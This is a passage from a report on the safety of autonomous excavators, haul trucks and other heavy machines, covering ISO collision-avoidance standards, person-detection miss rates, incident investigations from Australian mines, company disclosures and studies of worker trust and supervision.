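ISO (2026) published part 4, on swing, on 13 November. It covers systems that warn the operator or block the movement before a swing begins, but not automatic braking during a swing, which is the situation in the table above. Braking matters because people can walk into the path after the system has checked it. The Baidu excavator took 8.5 seconds to swing a full bucket to a truck, and a walking person covers almost 13 m in that time. Part 4 also does not cover the height of the boom and arm, or collisions with anything above the top of the cab.

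ISO's Part 5, which is still a draft, covers other movements, including counter-rotation of the tracks, reversing with a trailer, and vertical movement. Vertical movement matters to a crew in a trench because a bucket may come down on them.

In all of these parts, the operator remains responsible for safe operation because current technology cannot prevent collisions in every situation, as ISO explains in part 1. Removing the operator nearly eliminates the 2.5 seconds of human reaction time, which saves up to 28 m of the 161 m in the example at 40 km/h. But it also removes a second chance to notice the person. If the system misses one person in 100 and the operator independently overlooks one in ten, together they miss one in 1,000, so removing the operator makes a miss ten times as likely.

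Other features also depend on somebody in the cab. If the cab is empty, a fault signal is useless unless the machine acts on it by itself. ISO allows an override mode, in which the operator temporarily suspends warnings or interventions. On an autonomous machine, the person using the override may be a kilometre away, with a poorer view than the sensors have. A system that meets ISO 21815 may be a good component of an autonomous machine, but meeting the standard is not evidence that it can replace the operator.

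### What testers have measured

De Kock and Bennett (2016) describe an independent assessment of proximity detection systems for underground coal mines in Australia. Suppliers provided the systems, and Simtars, a testing organisation, ran the tests, which included scenarios with a vehicle and a person on foot. Mine operators could use the results to choose between products, and buyers of construction machines would also find such results useful.

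The most detailed false-alarm figures for excavators come from *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026), which tested two vision-language models, software that answers questions about photographs. Zhou built 355 pairs of images showing the same worker in the same scene, near an excavator in one image and far from it in the other, and asked the models whether each scene was hazardous.

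Qwen2.5-VL-7B misclassified 74% of the safe scenes as hazardous, and InternVL3.5-8B misclassified all of them. If one scene in 100 on a real site were dangerous, Qwen2.5-VL-7B would produce about 73 false alarms for each dangerous scene.

Zhou then looked for the cause. Each model's answer depends on a score, which can be written as:

score = b + Δ × r

Here r is 1 if the worker is near and 0 if far, Δ is the effect of moving the worker closer, and b is the score for a distant worker. The model reports a hazard if the total is above zero. The near image scored higher in 79% of pairs for the first model and 73% for the second, so distance affected both models' scores. But b was so high that most distant workers also triggered an alarm. The worker's presence affected the score 2.4 times as much as distance did in the first model and 3.2 times as much in the second. When Zhou removed the worker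 from the pictures, the first model's alarm rate fell to 11%.

These models had therefore learned that a worker and an excavator in the same picture usually mean danger. Zhou improved the first model by making its decision depend on its internal representation of the worker's position. The share of safe scenes that it wrongly flagged as dangerous fell from 64% to 42%, with no loss in detecting dangerous ones. Both models are small, and larger ones may do better.

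Autonomous machines can avoid this error by measuring the distance to a person and applying a fixed rule, but they have to find the person first. Developers usually report how well a detector finds people in a collection of images.

### Why an image score is not a miss rate

A detector draws boxes around the people in an image and gives each box a confidence score. Precision is the share of boxes that contain a person, and recall is the share of people who get a box. If the developer accepts boxes with lower confidence, recall goes up and precision usually goes down. *Average precision* summarises this trade-off across all confidence levels in one number. A machine on site uses one chosen confidence level, so an average precision of 90% does not mean that it misses 10% of people.

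A detector's miss rate per image can also be very different from its miss rate per encounter with a person. Suppose a camera takes ten pictures a second and the detector misses a person in 20% of them. If the misses are random, the chance of missing the person in all three pictures from the first 0.3 seconds of an encounter is 0.8%. But a worker kneeling behind a pipe in the first picture is still kneeling there in the third, so the miss rate per encounter could be close to 20%, about 25 times as high.

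Recall also depends on which images are in the test. Missing a distant person lowers it as much as missing one crouching beside the tracks, although only the second is in immediate danger. If 95% of the people in the test images are standing, a detector that misses every crouching person can still have a recall of 95%.

Test results are just as hard to convert into the number of false alarms an operator will get. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) tested detectors on aerial images from mountain searches. The researchers set each detector's confidence level at one location, aiming for 0.5 or 1 false detection per image, and kept that setting at other locations. No detector working alone stayed within its target at the new locations. The researchers also separate false detections from alerts to an operator, because a rock mistaken for a person in 100 consecutive images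 produces 100 false detections but may cause only one alert. Even one false alert per 10,000 images would add up to 36 in a ten-hour shift if the camera took ten images a second.

A better test would be to pull a dummy into the danger area on a sled many times, in different postures, and record each time whether the machine stopped and how far from the dummy. Showing a miss rate below one in 1,000 in a given condition takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss. At one encounter every two minutes, that is 100 hours of testing, which would be practical for a manufacturer. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 would take 10,000 hours.

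A test dummy has to produce the same sensor signals as a person. A hollow plastic mannequin probably reflects radar more weakly than a human body, so a radar could fail a test with it and still detect real people. With a metal frame inside the mannequin, a radar could pass the test and still miss real people. *Validation of Targets for Use in Evaluating Haul Truck Collision Warning*, by Girman, Jobes and Zhang of NIOSH, addresses the choice of target for haul trucks.

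### How false stops lead crews to switch systems off

An excavator that loads trucks for ten hours a day at the Baidu machine's pace makes about 1,450 cycles. If it stops needlessly in 1% of them, it makes 14 or 15 false stops a day, and if each takes five minutes to clear, the site loses more than an hour. With one real encounter a day, about 14 of every 15 stops are false, so the crew will reasonably expect the next one to be false too.

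ISO warns in ISO 16001 that people may ignore audible alarms if there are too many unwanted ones, and in ISO 21815-3 that this *alarm fatigue* can lead operators to ignore real risks. An autonomous machine has no operator in the cab to ignore an alarm, but the site manager can ask for a lower sensitivity or a smaller detection zone, and a remote operator can get used to overriding stops. These warnings are plausible and match what the mining workshop in Queensland reported, but they are weaker evidence than a count of how often crews disable a system.

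Designers can reduce false stops in ways that sacrifice little safety. Caterpillar's wheel loaders adjust their warning levels to ground speed, so a slow loader gives fewer nuisance alarms. Other methods reduce safety more. Suppose a camera misses one person in 100 and a radar independently misses one in ten. If either sensor can stop the machine, the pair misses one person in 1,000, but the machine stops for the false alarms of both. If both must agree, most of the false stops disappear, but the pair misses about 11 people in 100.

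### Caterpillar's decision to make detection standard

On 16 November 2026, Caterpillar (2026) announced that it would make collision warning and collision mitigation technologies standard on most of its new construction machines. The change will take effect throughout 2027 (The Construction Index, *Cat makes collision warning tech standard*, 2026). These technologies were previously optional on some models (RER, *Caterpillar Makes Advanced Safety Technologies Standard on Construction Equipment*, 2026).

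Gribbins (2026), in *Caterpillar Makes Its Collision Warning Technology Standard. Other Brands Should Follow*, reports that a machine's configuration determines whether it has radar, smart cameras, emergency braking or a feature that stops it from moving off towards a hazard when stationary. A buyer therefore has to check whether a particular machine only warns or can also brake.

The system for medium wheel loaders brakes automatically only in reverse. Its cameras detect people up to about 16 m behind the loader and 8 m to the side of its centreline. With a half-second delay and braking at 2 m/s² on level ground, the loader could stop within 16 m from about 25 km/h. On a slippery downhill slope, the safe speed would be lower.

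The decision will probably prevent some accidents, because many more drivers will get a warning about people behind them. It is weak evidence for autonomous machines, since Caterpillar describes the loader system as an aid to the operator and publishes the conditions in which it may fail. Better evidence could come from Caterpillar's fleet software, which can receive each detection in the loader's critical zone and would show how often people get too close. The software cannot count people the system misses, so somebody would have to compare its records with independent video or with accident rates per hour of work.

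### Keeping people out, or letting machines work among them

A fence that separates people from the machine works in dust and darkness, and it keeps out a crouching worker as well as a standing one. An excavator swinging at full speed may turn another 60° or more before it stops, so even perfect detection cannot protect somebody already close to the bucket's path. The manufacturer's warnings about its cameras and ISO's warnings about current technology also suggest that detection should not be the only protection.

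Separation also makes a site with a given detector much safer, because the detector has to work less often. Suppose a detector misses one person in 1,000. If ground crew enter the danger area 50 times a day, it misses somebody about every 20 working days. If barriers reduce this to one entry a week, it misses somebody about once in 19 years. Not every miss causes an injury, because the machine may be moving away from the person, but the ratio between the two cases stays the same.

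Supporters of shared work reply that much of construction cannot happen behind a fence. Pipe layers need the excavator to lower pipe into the trench where they stand, and surveyors check levels as it digs. A fenced circle 20 m across is wider than many streets. Fences also have to move with the work, and accidents around staffed machines show that people cross them. A detector still offers some protection if someone crosses the fence. It also monitors every direction its sensors cover, while a driver looking at the bucket can easily miss a person at the rear.

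This is a good argument for fitting detectors, including on staffed machines, but a weaker one for removing barriers, because the published tests of detection on construction machines do not yet provide comparable miss rates per encounter for autonomous machines and drivers. Without those rates, nobody can tell which is safer among ground crew.

The two approaches also work together. ISO 21815-3 allows a physical or virtual barrier to reduce the area in which a system must react, provided the system can take the barrier into account. If there is a wall behind the excavator, its sensors don't have to cover the street beyond, which reduces false stops.

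Where people must work nearby, the machine can slow down as they approach. If the nearest worker is 20° ahead of the counterweight, an excavator with the half-second delay and the stronger brakes can swing at up to 27° a second, or about 4.6 turns a minute, and still stop in time. Lowering pipe to a crew would need much slower movement, or an operator at the controls. The machine must still detect the worker, so the slow zone needs its own encounter tests, with dummies kneeling in trenches and standing behind the boom.

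## Operating records from mines and construction sites

The owner of an operating machine can count the hours it runs, the stops that need a person to step in, the near misses and the injuries. Mines have the longest record because driverless haul trucks have worked in them for more than ten years. Construction companies have only just begun to run earthmoving machines with empty cabs and have published little about the results.

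### How much driverless trucks have done

GlobalData counted 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026, 3,843 of them in China (*Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026*, 2026). The count includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which may still have drivers, so fewer than 5,684 were running on their own. A year earlier, China had 2,090 autonomous trucks and Australia, with the next largest fleet, had 1,024, according to the trade site Mining Technology.

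Companies often publish totals of tonnes moved and kilometres travelled. Caterpillar's *Milestone* (2022) announced that trucks with its system had moved more than 5 billion tonnes. According to *Not so autonomous*, the iron ore miner Fortescue claimed in February 2019 that its driverless trucks had safely travelled 24.7 million km since 2012. If those trucks averaged 20 km/h, they had driven for about 1.2 million hours. Even if no one died in that time, the true rate could be as high as one death every 400,000 hours under the 3/T rule from the field trials.

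### Whether they have fewer accidents

*From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) analyses 998 safety incidents with driverless and manual haul trucks at one Western Australian mine. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) cites this study and identifies the mine as BHP's Jimblebar. It also reports a comparison by the mining company Rio Tinto, and the trade journal AMSJ reports one by BHP.

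| Result | Comparison | Whose figures |
|---|---|---|
| 866 incidents per million hours for driverless trucks, 968 for manual ones | Two kinds of truck at Jimblebar, financial years 2014 to 2018 | University researchers, from the mine's records |
| Overall haul truck incident rate down by more than 90% | Jimblebar over four years that spanned the change to driverless trucks | The same study |
| 75% fewer collision incidents | Jimblebar and BHP's mines without driverless trucks | BHP |
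| About a tenth as many collision near misses | Rio Tinto's driverless and manual sites | Rio Tinto |

All four results favour driverless trucks, but the top two differ widely. Replacing trucks that have 968 incidents per million hours with trucks that have 866 would lower a mine's rate by only 11%, so most of the 90% fall must have come from rates that dropped over time. Perhaps the mine improved its roads, rules and training, or the driverless system got better. Yearly figures for each kind of truck would distinguish between these explanations.

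The 11% difference is also statistically weak. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time, even if the 998 incidents were split evenly between the two kinds of truck, which would make a difference easiest to detect.

The driverless trucks may have done somewhat better than the count suggests, because replays of their movements can reveal near misses that nobody reported. In one case that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe, replays showed that the driver of a light vehicle had failed to give way and passed less than 10 m from a turning driverless truck, which had stopped. The driver did not report it. When a person drives the truck, a near miss like this may be recorded only if somebody reports it.

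The companies' comparisons between whole sites are harder to interpret because mines differ in layout, traffic and management. A driverless site also has fewer people on its roads, so it can have fewer injuries even if each remaining person is in as much danger as before.

Pascoe and colleagues argue that automation changed the mine's risks without eliminating them. The most common hazard was the driver's awareness for manual trucks and the condition of the haul road for driverless trucks.

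Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found a similar pattern in 53 incident summaries that Western Australia's mining regulator published for driverless trucks between January 2010 and May 2021. In 18 of them, a vehicle with a driver entered the path of a driverless truck, and seven of those incidents ended in a collision. Ten involved trucks losing traction on wet roads. Some had little to do with automation, such as a lightning strike on a truck. The summaries can't be used to calculate an accident rate, because the regulator publishes them to help other mines learn from the incidents and does not give operating hours.

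### Jimblebar and Christmas Creek, 2019

In March 2019, an empty driverless truck at BHP's Jimblebar mine lost traction during a storm and slid into the path of a loaded one. The empty truck was moving at about 14 km/h and the loaded one at 27 km/h, according to ATN's *Incidents at BHP and Fortescue mines attract Department of Mines, Industry Regulation*. Nobody was hurt. BHP had a procedure for restricting the trucks' speed but had not applied it because the weather changed suddenly. The regulator issued an improvement notice that required adequate controls while it investigated.

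A speed limit that a person has to switch on works only if that person learns about the rain in time. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues note that control room staff have no direct information about the road surface and rely on people in the pit to report it. Wet ground greatly lengthens the stopping distance. With a one-second delay, a truck at 27 km/h stops in about 22 m if it can brake at 2 m/s², but needs about 64 m if the surface allows only 0.5 m/s².

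Braking can also make a slide worse. In 2017 an empty driverless truck was going down a curved 7° ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost grip. It slowed to 9 km/h, left its planned path, braked hard and slid into the bank beside the ramp. The initial investigation indicated that somebody had put too much water on the ramp, and engineers concluded that the truck had operated as designed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suggest that emergency braking may not be the best response when a truck is already sliding.

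The other collision happened in February 2019 at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine, where a driverless truck reversed slowly into a parked one. The moving truck's rear corner hit the parked truck's cab, according to AMSJ's *Autonomous truck incident FMG*. In a newspaper account quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, the reversing truck stopped when it lost its wi-fi connection. When the connection returned, its lidar detected the truck behind it and it stayed still, but then it reversed anyway.

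Fortescue's chief executive said that the collision was not the result of any failure of the autonomous system (Burton, 2019, *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident*). Even if every component followed its instructions, the truck was supposed to avoid other trucks, so the fault would lie in the instructions or with whoever released the truck. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues conclude that there was some kind of failure involving the wi-fi connection.

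### A bulldozer that reversed into an excavator

The accident most relevant to building sites happened on 27 May 2019 at Wilpinjong, a coal mine in New South Wales, when a semi-autonomous bulldozer reversed into a 120-tonne excavator that had a person in its cab. *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (NSW Resources Regulator, 2019) explains the causes in unusual detail.

The bulldozers at Wilpinjong push rock along parallel lanes called slots. The work area was about 300 m long and 135 m wide and had 30 slots. An excavator clears loose material from behind the slots, at the foot of a rock face, and heaps it into a bank that separates the excavator from the bulldozers. Usually the excavator works in one half of the area while the bulldozers work in the other.

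On the day of the accident, a trainee was overseeing three bulldozers from a trailer while an experienced colleague supervised. The trainee had to drive the first push in each slot by remote control. The bulldozer then repeated it alone for up to 12 passes before someone had to reconnect.

The excavator's operator spent part of the morning on top of the rock face, on a supervisor's instructions, then refuelled and had lunch. At 1.30 pm the operator went back to work behind the slots, believing that all the bulldozers had moved to the other half, but one had not. About ten minutes later the excavator reached the end of the bank and moved into slot 16 as that bulldozer was reversing.

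Several safeguards could have prevented the collision:

| Safeguard | Why it did not work |
|---|---|
| Bank of material between the excavator and the slots | There was no bank behind slot 16 |
| Rule against staffed machines in an active slot | The excavator's operator did not know the slot was active |
| Conversation before work resumed | Nobody mentioned which slots the bulldozers were in |
| Software boundaries around the area | One sounded an alarm when a vehicle crossed it and the other kept bulldozers in, but the excavator was already inside both |
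| Position tracking | The excavator did not have the bulldozers' tracking system, and a damaged boom sensor had disabled its other one |
| The excavator operator's view | Heaped material hid the bulldozers |
| Cameras on the bulldozers | The trainee was looking for a fault on another machine, and this bulldozer's pictures were in a small side panel |

The bulldozer pushed the excavator about 1.5 m sideways into the rock face. It then kept reversing towards its programmed position and hit the excavator several more times. The excavator's operator tried to call for help, but the radio channel was busy. The bulldozer stopped about 14 seconds after the first contact because its software treats five seconds of track slip as a fault. The operator was not injured. The regulator noted that the excavator's cab was at about the same height as the bulldozer's ripper, the heavy digging attachment at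 its rear, so a collision at a different angle could have been much worse.

The failures of the seven safeguards were connected. The rule, the conversation and the operator's decision to drive past the end of the bank all depended on knowing where the bulldozers were, so one mistaken belief about their location made all three fail. The broken sensor disabled the system that might have corrected that belief. A site could avoid this by requiring any machine with a failed tracker to leave the zone, or by stopping the autonomous machines until it has left.

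### Two trucks that drove off as people boarded them

*Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*, from Western Australia's workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes how two operators at an open pit in the state had a narrow escape in December 2019 even though the trucks involved were working as designed.

Two driverless trucks stopped after a trailer providing wireless coverage failed. The trucks were still connected, but other vehicles nearby had lost contact, and the system keeps driverless trucks out of a "safety bubble" around any such vehicle. Staff believed that the trucks had lost their connection and could not restart by themselves, so they sent two operators to drive them away.

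Staff also gave instructions to deactivate the vehicles in the area. When the last disconnected vehicle was deactivated, its bubble disappeared and nothing was holding the trucks. The trucks sounded their horns twice and resumed their previous task as the operators were about to board. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

The operators did not notice the trucks' status lights. The trucks were in "exception" mode, in which they can restart by themselves, rather than "suspended" mode, in which they are safe to approach. They did not detect the people beside them. WorkSafe WA also lists the staff's ability to override critical safety functions, and earlier communication problems that may have made the operators less wary.

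A step in the recovery itself released the trucks, so this kind of accident is hard to foresee from a list of broken parts. Something similar could happen with an excavator that stops because a worker's radio tag has failed. If the worker switches the tag off to replace the battery, the software may no longer have a reason to keep the excavator stopped. The safest rule is probably that a machine stays stopped until a person deliberately releases that particular machine, and that people lock it in a mode it can't leave by itself before they approach it.

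### What carries over to building sites

Autonomous machines are easier to run in mines than on building sites. Unlike an excavator, a haul truck follows a mapped road and can stop for anything in its lane. The mine's owner decides who comes in and can put a tracking screen in every vehicle, whereas the subcontractors and delivery drivers on a building site change from week to week. The owner can also spread the cost of a radio network and a control room over many years, while a contractor might need the same equipment for one summer.

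Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found no reports of injuries from autonomous underground loaders, and they think this is partly because mines keep people and all other equipment out of the zones where the loaders work. This is evidence that separation works, but it provides little evidence of how well a loader would detect a person who entered the zone.

The accident rates from mines therefore can't be applied to excavators on building sites, but several of the causes can.

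#### Differences between the software's map and the ground

In 2014 a driverless truck turned into the path of a water cart at night, and the cart's driver suffered minor injuries. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the truck was turning into a loop that existed in the control system, but nobody had marked the intersection on the ground or told the drivers about it. The cart had a screen that showed the truck's path, but the driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. The truck detected the cart but was moving at about 40 km/h and couldn't stop in time.

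#### Mistakes in drawing boundaries

In 2018 an autonomous drilling rig crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working, because somebody had entered the wrong boundary in the software. Workers saw it and called the control room, and the rig stopped about 15 m from a staffed one. Building sites have to redraw their boundaries more often than mines. If a crew redraws one every working day and makes a serious mistake one time in 200, the site will average more than one wrong boundary a year.

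#### Collisions with things the sensors should detect

Another autonomous drilling rig hit a parked light vehicle in 2018. The published summary does not explain why its obstacle detection failed. The mine stopped the rest of its autonomous rigs while it tested their detection systems, a sensible precaution because identical software may fail in the same way on every machine.

### Excavators and rollers on construction sites

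Bedrock has run the most prominent test so far of autonomous digging on ordinary building sites. In 2025 its excavators, still supervised by people, moved more than 65,000 cubic yards (about 50,000 m³) of earth and rock at a factory site in the American Southwest, according to ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project*. The excavators weighed 20 to 80 tons and loaded trucks driven by people. The contractor, Sundt, planned to move about 700,000 cubic yards in total, and its project manager said Bedrock's machines accounted for about 10% of the equipment use.

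If one excavator of that size loads 150 to 300 m³ an hour, it would need between 170 and 330 hours to move 50,000 m³. That is two to four weeks on the site's schedule of 12 hours a day, seven days a week, which is much longer than most research trials but too short to reveal rare failures.

The excavators that began working with empty cabs in August 2026 are on a water treatment project in Nevada and on earthmoving sites in Texas. Oitzman reports that they do early, rough work, such as clearing ground, cutting and filling, and preparing for foundations. Bedrock plans to fit its equipment to contractors' existing excavators but has so far deployed only new ones that it fitted and tested at its headquarters. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Peterson, expected the equipment to be running on partners' machines by the end of 2026. The record from new machines will only partly apply to existing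 excavators with worn hydraulics.

Peterson says an excavator monitors its own progress and will "call home if it gets stuck". The number of these calls per hour would be one of the most useful figures Bedrock could publish, and the company presumably has the data.

According to Construction Dive, Bedrock also claims that its excavators stop automatically when a person or object gets too close, operate only in approved conditions, and pause if the system detects a fault. They do not yet work at night. In ENR, chief executive Boris Sofman described software boundaries as a way to keep the machines from coming into contact with people on the site. By August 2026 Peterson was describing machines that "operate around people", with water trucks driving up to them. Bedrock's safety claim therefore now depends much more on detecting people and objects, and a year without an injury inside a closed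 zone would be little evidence for that claim.

#### A trenching company with eight safety measures

*Artificial intelligence-based vehicular automation fitted to excavators to automate trenching*, a 2023 case study by the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), examines an unnamed American company with fewer than 50 employees. The company fits sensors and software to excavators that dig trenches, mainly for solar and wind farms, pipelines and agriculture. The excavators can work with an operator in the cab or under remote oversight.

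The company installs eight safety measures. A video feed and a proximity radar detect what is near the excavator. Alarms warn people, and coloured lights show the system's state. A software boundary confines the excavator to its work area, and physical barriers mark the same boundary on the ground. There are also two emergency stop buttons, one wired and one wireless.

Of the eight measures, only the cameras and the radar can respond to a person who has crossed the barrier unnoticed. The emergency stops work only if someone sees the danger, and the alarms and lights work only if someone reacts to them. The software boundary doesn't help a person who is already inside it.

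The company trained its detection software on more than 1.7 million examples of pedestrians. The system recognises a person in less than a second and pauses the excavator until it is safe to continue. That may still be too slow for an excavator swinging at full speed, and ISO 16001 allows only 0.3 seconds. The case study also calls the system very safe because cameras can cover every blind spot. That claim is too optimistic for a site with dust and soil heaps.

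The company says that no incidents have been reported. EU-OSHA's information came from interviews inside companies, and this company learns about incidents when its customers report them. A customer might see no reason to report a near miss. The case study also does not give the number of machines or operating hours, so this record could cover anything from a few hundred hours to many thousands.

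The company is more cautious about buried pipes. It recommends experienced workers for sites such as city centres, because they may be able to feel the resistance of a water line that the excavator's system has not detected.

#### Rollers and dams

*Autonomous Equipment Creeps Even Closer to Conventional Jobsites* (Raczon, 2026) describes three autonomous rollers compacting the ground for a new runway in Puerto Rico in September 2026 under one operator. Rolling a runway is probably about as close as construction gets to the conditions in a mine, because the area is large and flat, the machines repeat the same passes, and a contractor can often keep other people out. Having one person run three machines carries the risk seen at Wilpinjong, where the trainee was attending to one bulldozer while another reversed into the excavator.

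In Japan, the contractor Kajima has used autonomous bulldozers, rollers and dump trucks to build dams, including the Naruse Dam in Akita. Dams suit automation for similar reasons, since the machines spread and compact one layer after another in a closed area for months. Success there would be good evidence that the machines can perform well on other dams and large embankments, but weaker evidence that they can do so on a street where pipe layers stand in the trench.

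### What the excavator companies disclose

The table shows what ENR, Oitzman, Construction Dive and EU-OSHA report about the excavators. All the figures come from the companies or their customers.

| Deployment | Volume moved | Operating hours | Interventions | Near misses | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, supervised, 2025 | 65,000 cubic yards | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
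| Bedrock, empty cabs, from August 2026 | Not given, only the size of the projects | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Trenching company, to 2023 | Not given | Not given | Not given | None reported to the company | None reported to the company |

Bedrock says it trained its model on tens of thousands of hours in the field, but that figure does not show how long the finished system has worked without help.

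The missing figures don't suggest that the machines are dangerous, since new companies rarely publish their operating data and Bedrock's operator-free excavators had only just started work when these reports appeared. But a contractor can't use cubic yards to compare an autonomous excavator with a staffed one. Researchers could compare autonomous and staffed trucks at Jimblebar because the mine had counted both incidents and hours, and a contractor could count both for its excavators.

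### How many hours would show that machines are safer than people

The death rate in American construction is about 10 per 100,000 full-time workers a year. At 2,000 hours per worker, this is:

10 / (100,000 × 2,000) = 5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour

For 95% confidence that its death rate is below 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, a fleet of autonomous machines would have to run for 3 / (5 × 10⁻⁸) = 60 million hours without causing a death, by the 3/T rule. If it caused one death, it would need about 95 million hours.

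The target would be much harder to reach in Great Britain. HSE counted 25 construction deaths in the year to March 2026. With about 2.1 million workers, that is 1.2 deaths per 100,000, or 6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, so the fleet would need 500 million hours to reach the target. A single year can be unusually good, so the five-year average of 37 deaths, which gives 340 million hours, may be a fairer basis.

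These rates are only rough benchmarks, because they include workers who fell from roofs and exclude members of the public. A better benchmark is the death rate per hour of machine work, which can be roughly estimated for excavators and backhoe loaders. NIOSH counted about 38 deaths a year from these machines in the 1990s. If they worked 300 million hours a year, which is a guess, the rate was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. An autonomous fleet would need to work about 24 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower.

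If all 5,684 of the world's autonomous haul trucks ran for 5,000 hours a year, they would log 28 million hours a year and pass 60 million in just over two years. To use this as evidence, the owners would have to pool their records of hours and deaths. The result would be an average over several makers' systems and would apply only to haul trucks. A fleet of 100 autonomous excavators working 2,500 hours a year would need 240 years to reach 60 million hours, and their software would change many times in that period.

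Injuries and near misses are much more frequent, so they can provide an answer sooner. The table applies the same rule to different events. Its injury rate of 2 per 100 full-time workers a year is a round figure close to the US rate for construction, and its incident rate is the rate for manual trucks at Jimblebar.

| Event | Rate with people at the controls, per hour | Hours needed without one | Time for 100 machines |
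|---|---|---|---|
| Death, British rate | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 500 million | 2,000 years |
| Death, American rate | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 60 million | 240 years |
| Recorded injury | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 14 months |
| Haul truck incident | 9.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,100 | 5 days |

An autonomous fleet is unlikely to go 3,100 hours without an incident unless it is far safer than human operators, so a realistic study would count incidents for both autonomous and staffed machines. Suppose staffed machines have 968 incidents per million hours and autonomous ones have half as many. A study with about 49,000 hours for each kind would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Twenty machines of each kind could log those hours in a year.

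The main objection is that fewer near misses need not mean fewer deaths. Automation changes which accidents happen, as it did at Jimblebar, so a fleet could halve its near misses by eliminating minor scrapes while exposing workers who board stopped machines to a rare but deadly new danger. Counting only events that could have killed somebody reduces this problem, since it includes the two trucks that drove off during boarding but excludes a scraped bank. Such events are rarer, so the study would need more hours.

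The definition of a near miss also has to be the same for staffed and autonomous machines. A contractor could define it as any moment when a person on foot is within a moving excavator's stopping distance. Fixed cameras around the site could then record these moments for both kinds of machine, including those when the autonomous excavator's own sensors missed the person.

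## Studies of operators, supervisors and ground crews

Researchers use questionnaires, interviews and experiments to try to find out what people expect a truck to do. Operating records rarely show this, even when they show that somebody drove in front of a moving truck.

### Calibrated trust

*Toward a Framework for Trust Building between Humans and Robots* (Chang and Hasanzadeh, 2024) adopts a widely used definition of trust as the attitude that a partner will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Trust is *calibrated* when people rely on a machine only as far as its abilities justify. A worker with calibrated trust might let an excavator finish a trench floor unwatched but refuse to kneel behind it.

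Some people rely on a machine too much. The light-vehicle driver who failed to give way to a turning driverless truck in Western Australia may have done so. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think the driver probably went ahead deliberately, sure that the truck would stop. On a wet road the truck might have slid, and relying on it to stop could have been fatal.

Other people refuse to rely on a machine that may be working properly. When the Japanese contractor Obayashi used robots to build a dam, it estimated the productivity gain at only about 10%. Robotics and Automation News (2020) reported that the main reason was the relatively large number of workers who stayed on site to watch the robots and step in. That caution may have been sensible with new equipment, but it becomes a mistake if the workers rarely have to step in, because it keeps people near moving machinery for little benefit.

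Experience on site is a poor guide to how far a machine can be trusted. Suppose an excavator's detector misses one person in 100, and a worker walks behind the machine twice each working day for four weeks. The chance that the detector works all 40 times is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, so about two workers in three would never see a miss and could easily conclude that the machine always stops. A contractor can correct this by telling the crew the detection test results, including the miss rate for people who are kneeling.

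### Surveys and experiments with workers

Chang and Hasanzadeh searched for research on trust in robots and automation published between 2010 and 2023 and kept 115 studies, only seven of which concerned construction. About five of the seven measured trust by asking workers to report their own. Most looked at a single influence on trust and treated trust as fixed, although it changes as people watch a machine succeed or fail.

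*Assessing Trust in Construction AI-Powered Collaborative Robots using Structural Equation Modeling* (Emaminejad, Kath and Akhavian, 2023) surveyed 600 people across the United States who work in architecture, engineering and construction, and used their answers to estimate how their attitudes affect one another. Safety and reliability were significant factors in whether people would adopt robots that work beside them. In interviews for *Trust in Construction AI-Powered Collaborative Robots* (Emaminejad and Akhavian, 2023), practitioners also named cost and uncertainty about change as barriers to trust. These findings help a company plan how to introduce such robots, but people may behave differently beside a 20-ton excavator than they do when answering questions about robots in general.

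The 600 people's answers are also not evidence that any machine is safe, because training can raise trust while the machine stays the same. In an experiment with 50 construction workers who controlled a demolition robot remotely, those who trained in virtual reality came to trust the robot more than those who trained in person with an expert. They also had better awareness of the situation, so the training was probably useful, but it did not make the robot itself safer.

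Virtual reality lets researchers stage failures that would be dangerous on site. In *Attributing responsibility for performance failure on worker-robot trust in construction collaborative tasks*, people laid bricks with simulated robots that sometimes failed. Their trust in a robot depended on whether they blamed the robot or themselves, and seeing one robot fail changed their trust in the others. On a site with machines from several companies, an unreliable roller could therefore make crews avoid another company's reliable excavator, or a reliable roller could make them careless around an unreliable excavator.

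People may stand closer to a simulated bucket than to a real one because the simulated one can't hurt them. The more useful experiments record what people do, such as how far away they stand, whether they look up and how quickly they move. Those measurements can show that a crew misunderstands a machine, but not how often the machine's detector fails.

### How many machines one person can watch

Kajima has had a few people run an unusually large number of autonomous machines. According to *自動化施工システムA4CSEL®によるDXソリューション* (2024), by two of its engineers, 出石 and 浜本, three controllers working in shifts ran 14 bulldozers, rollers and dump trucks at the Naruse Dam from a control room in Kanagawa, hundreds of kilometres away. If all three were on duty together, each had about five machines. On an earthworks site in Sendai, one person oversaw an autonomous bulldozer, an autonomous roller and four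 dump trucks with drivers.

Kajima reports no accidents at the Naruse dam between 2020 and July 2024. That record doesn't show that five machines per person is safe elsewhere, since dam construction suits automation unusually well.

A supervisor's workload depends on how often machines need help and how long the help takes. If each machine needs help about once every two hours, for about five minutes each time, a person supervising six machines will already be busy when about one request in five arrives. With 14 machines, that rises to about half. These figures assume that requests arrive independently, but rain or a failed radio mast can stop every machine at once.

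Problems that no machine reports are harder for a supervisor to notice. If a supervisor looks at five screens in turn for ten seconds each, each machine goes unwatched for 40 seconds at a time, long enough for a bulldozer reversing at 6 km/h to travel 67 m. The trainee at Wilpinjong missed a reversing bulldozer in a similar way.

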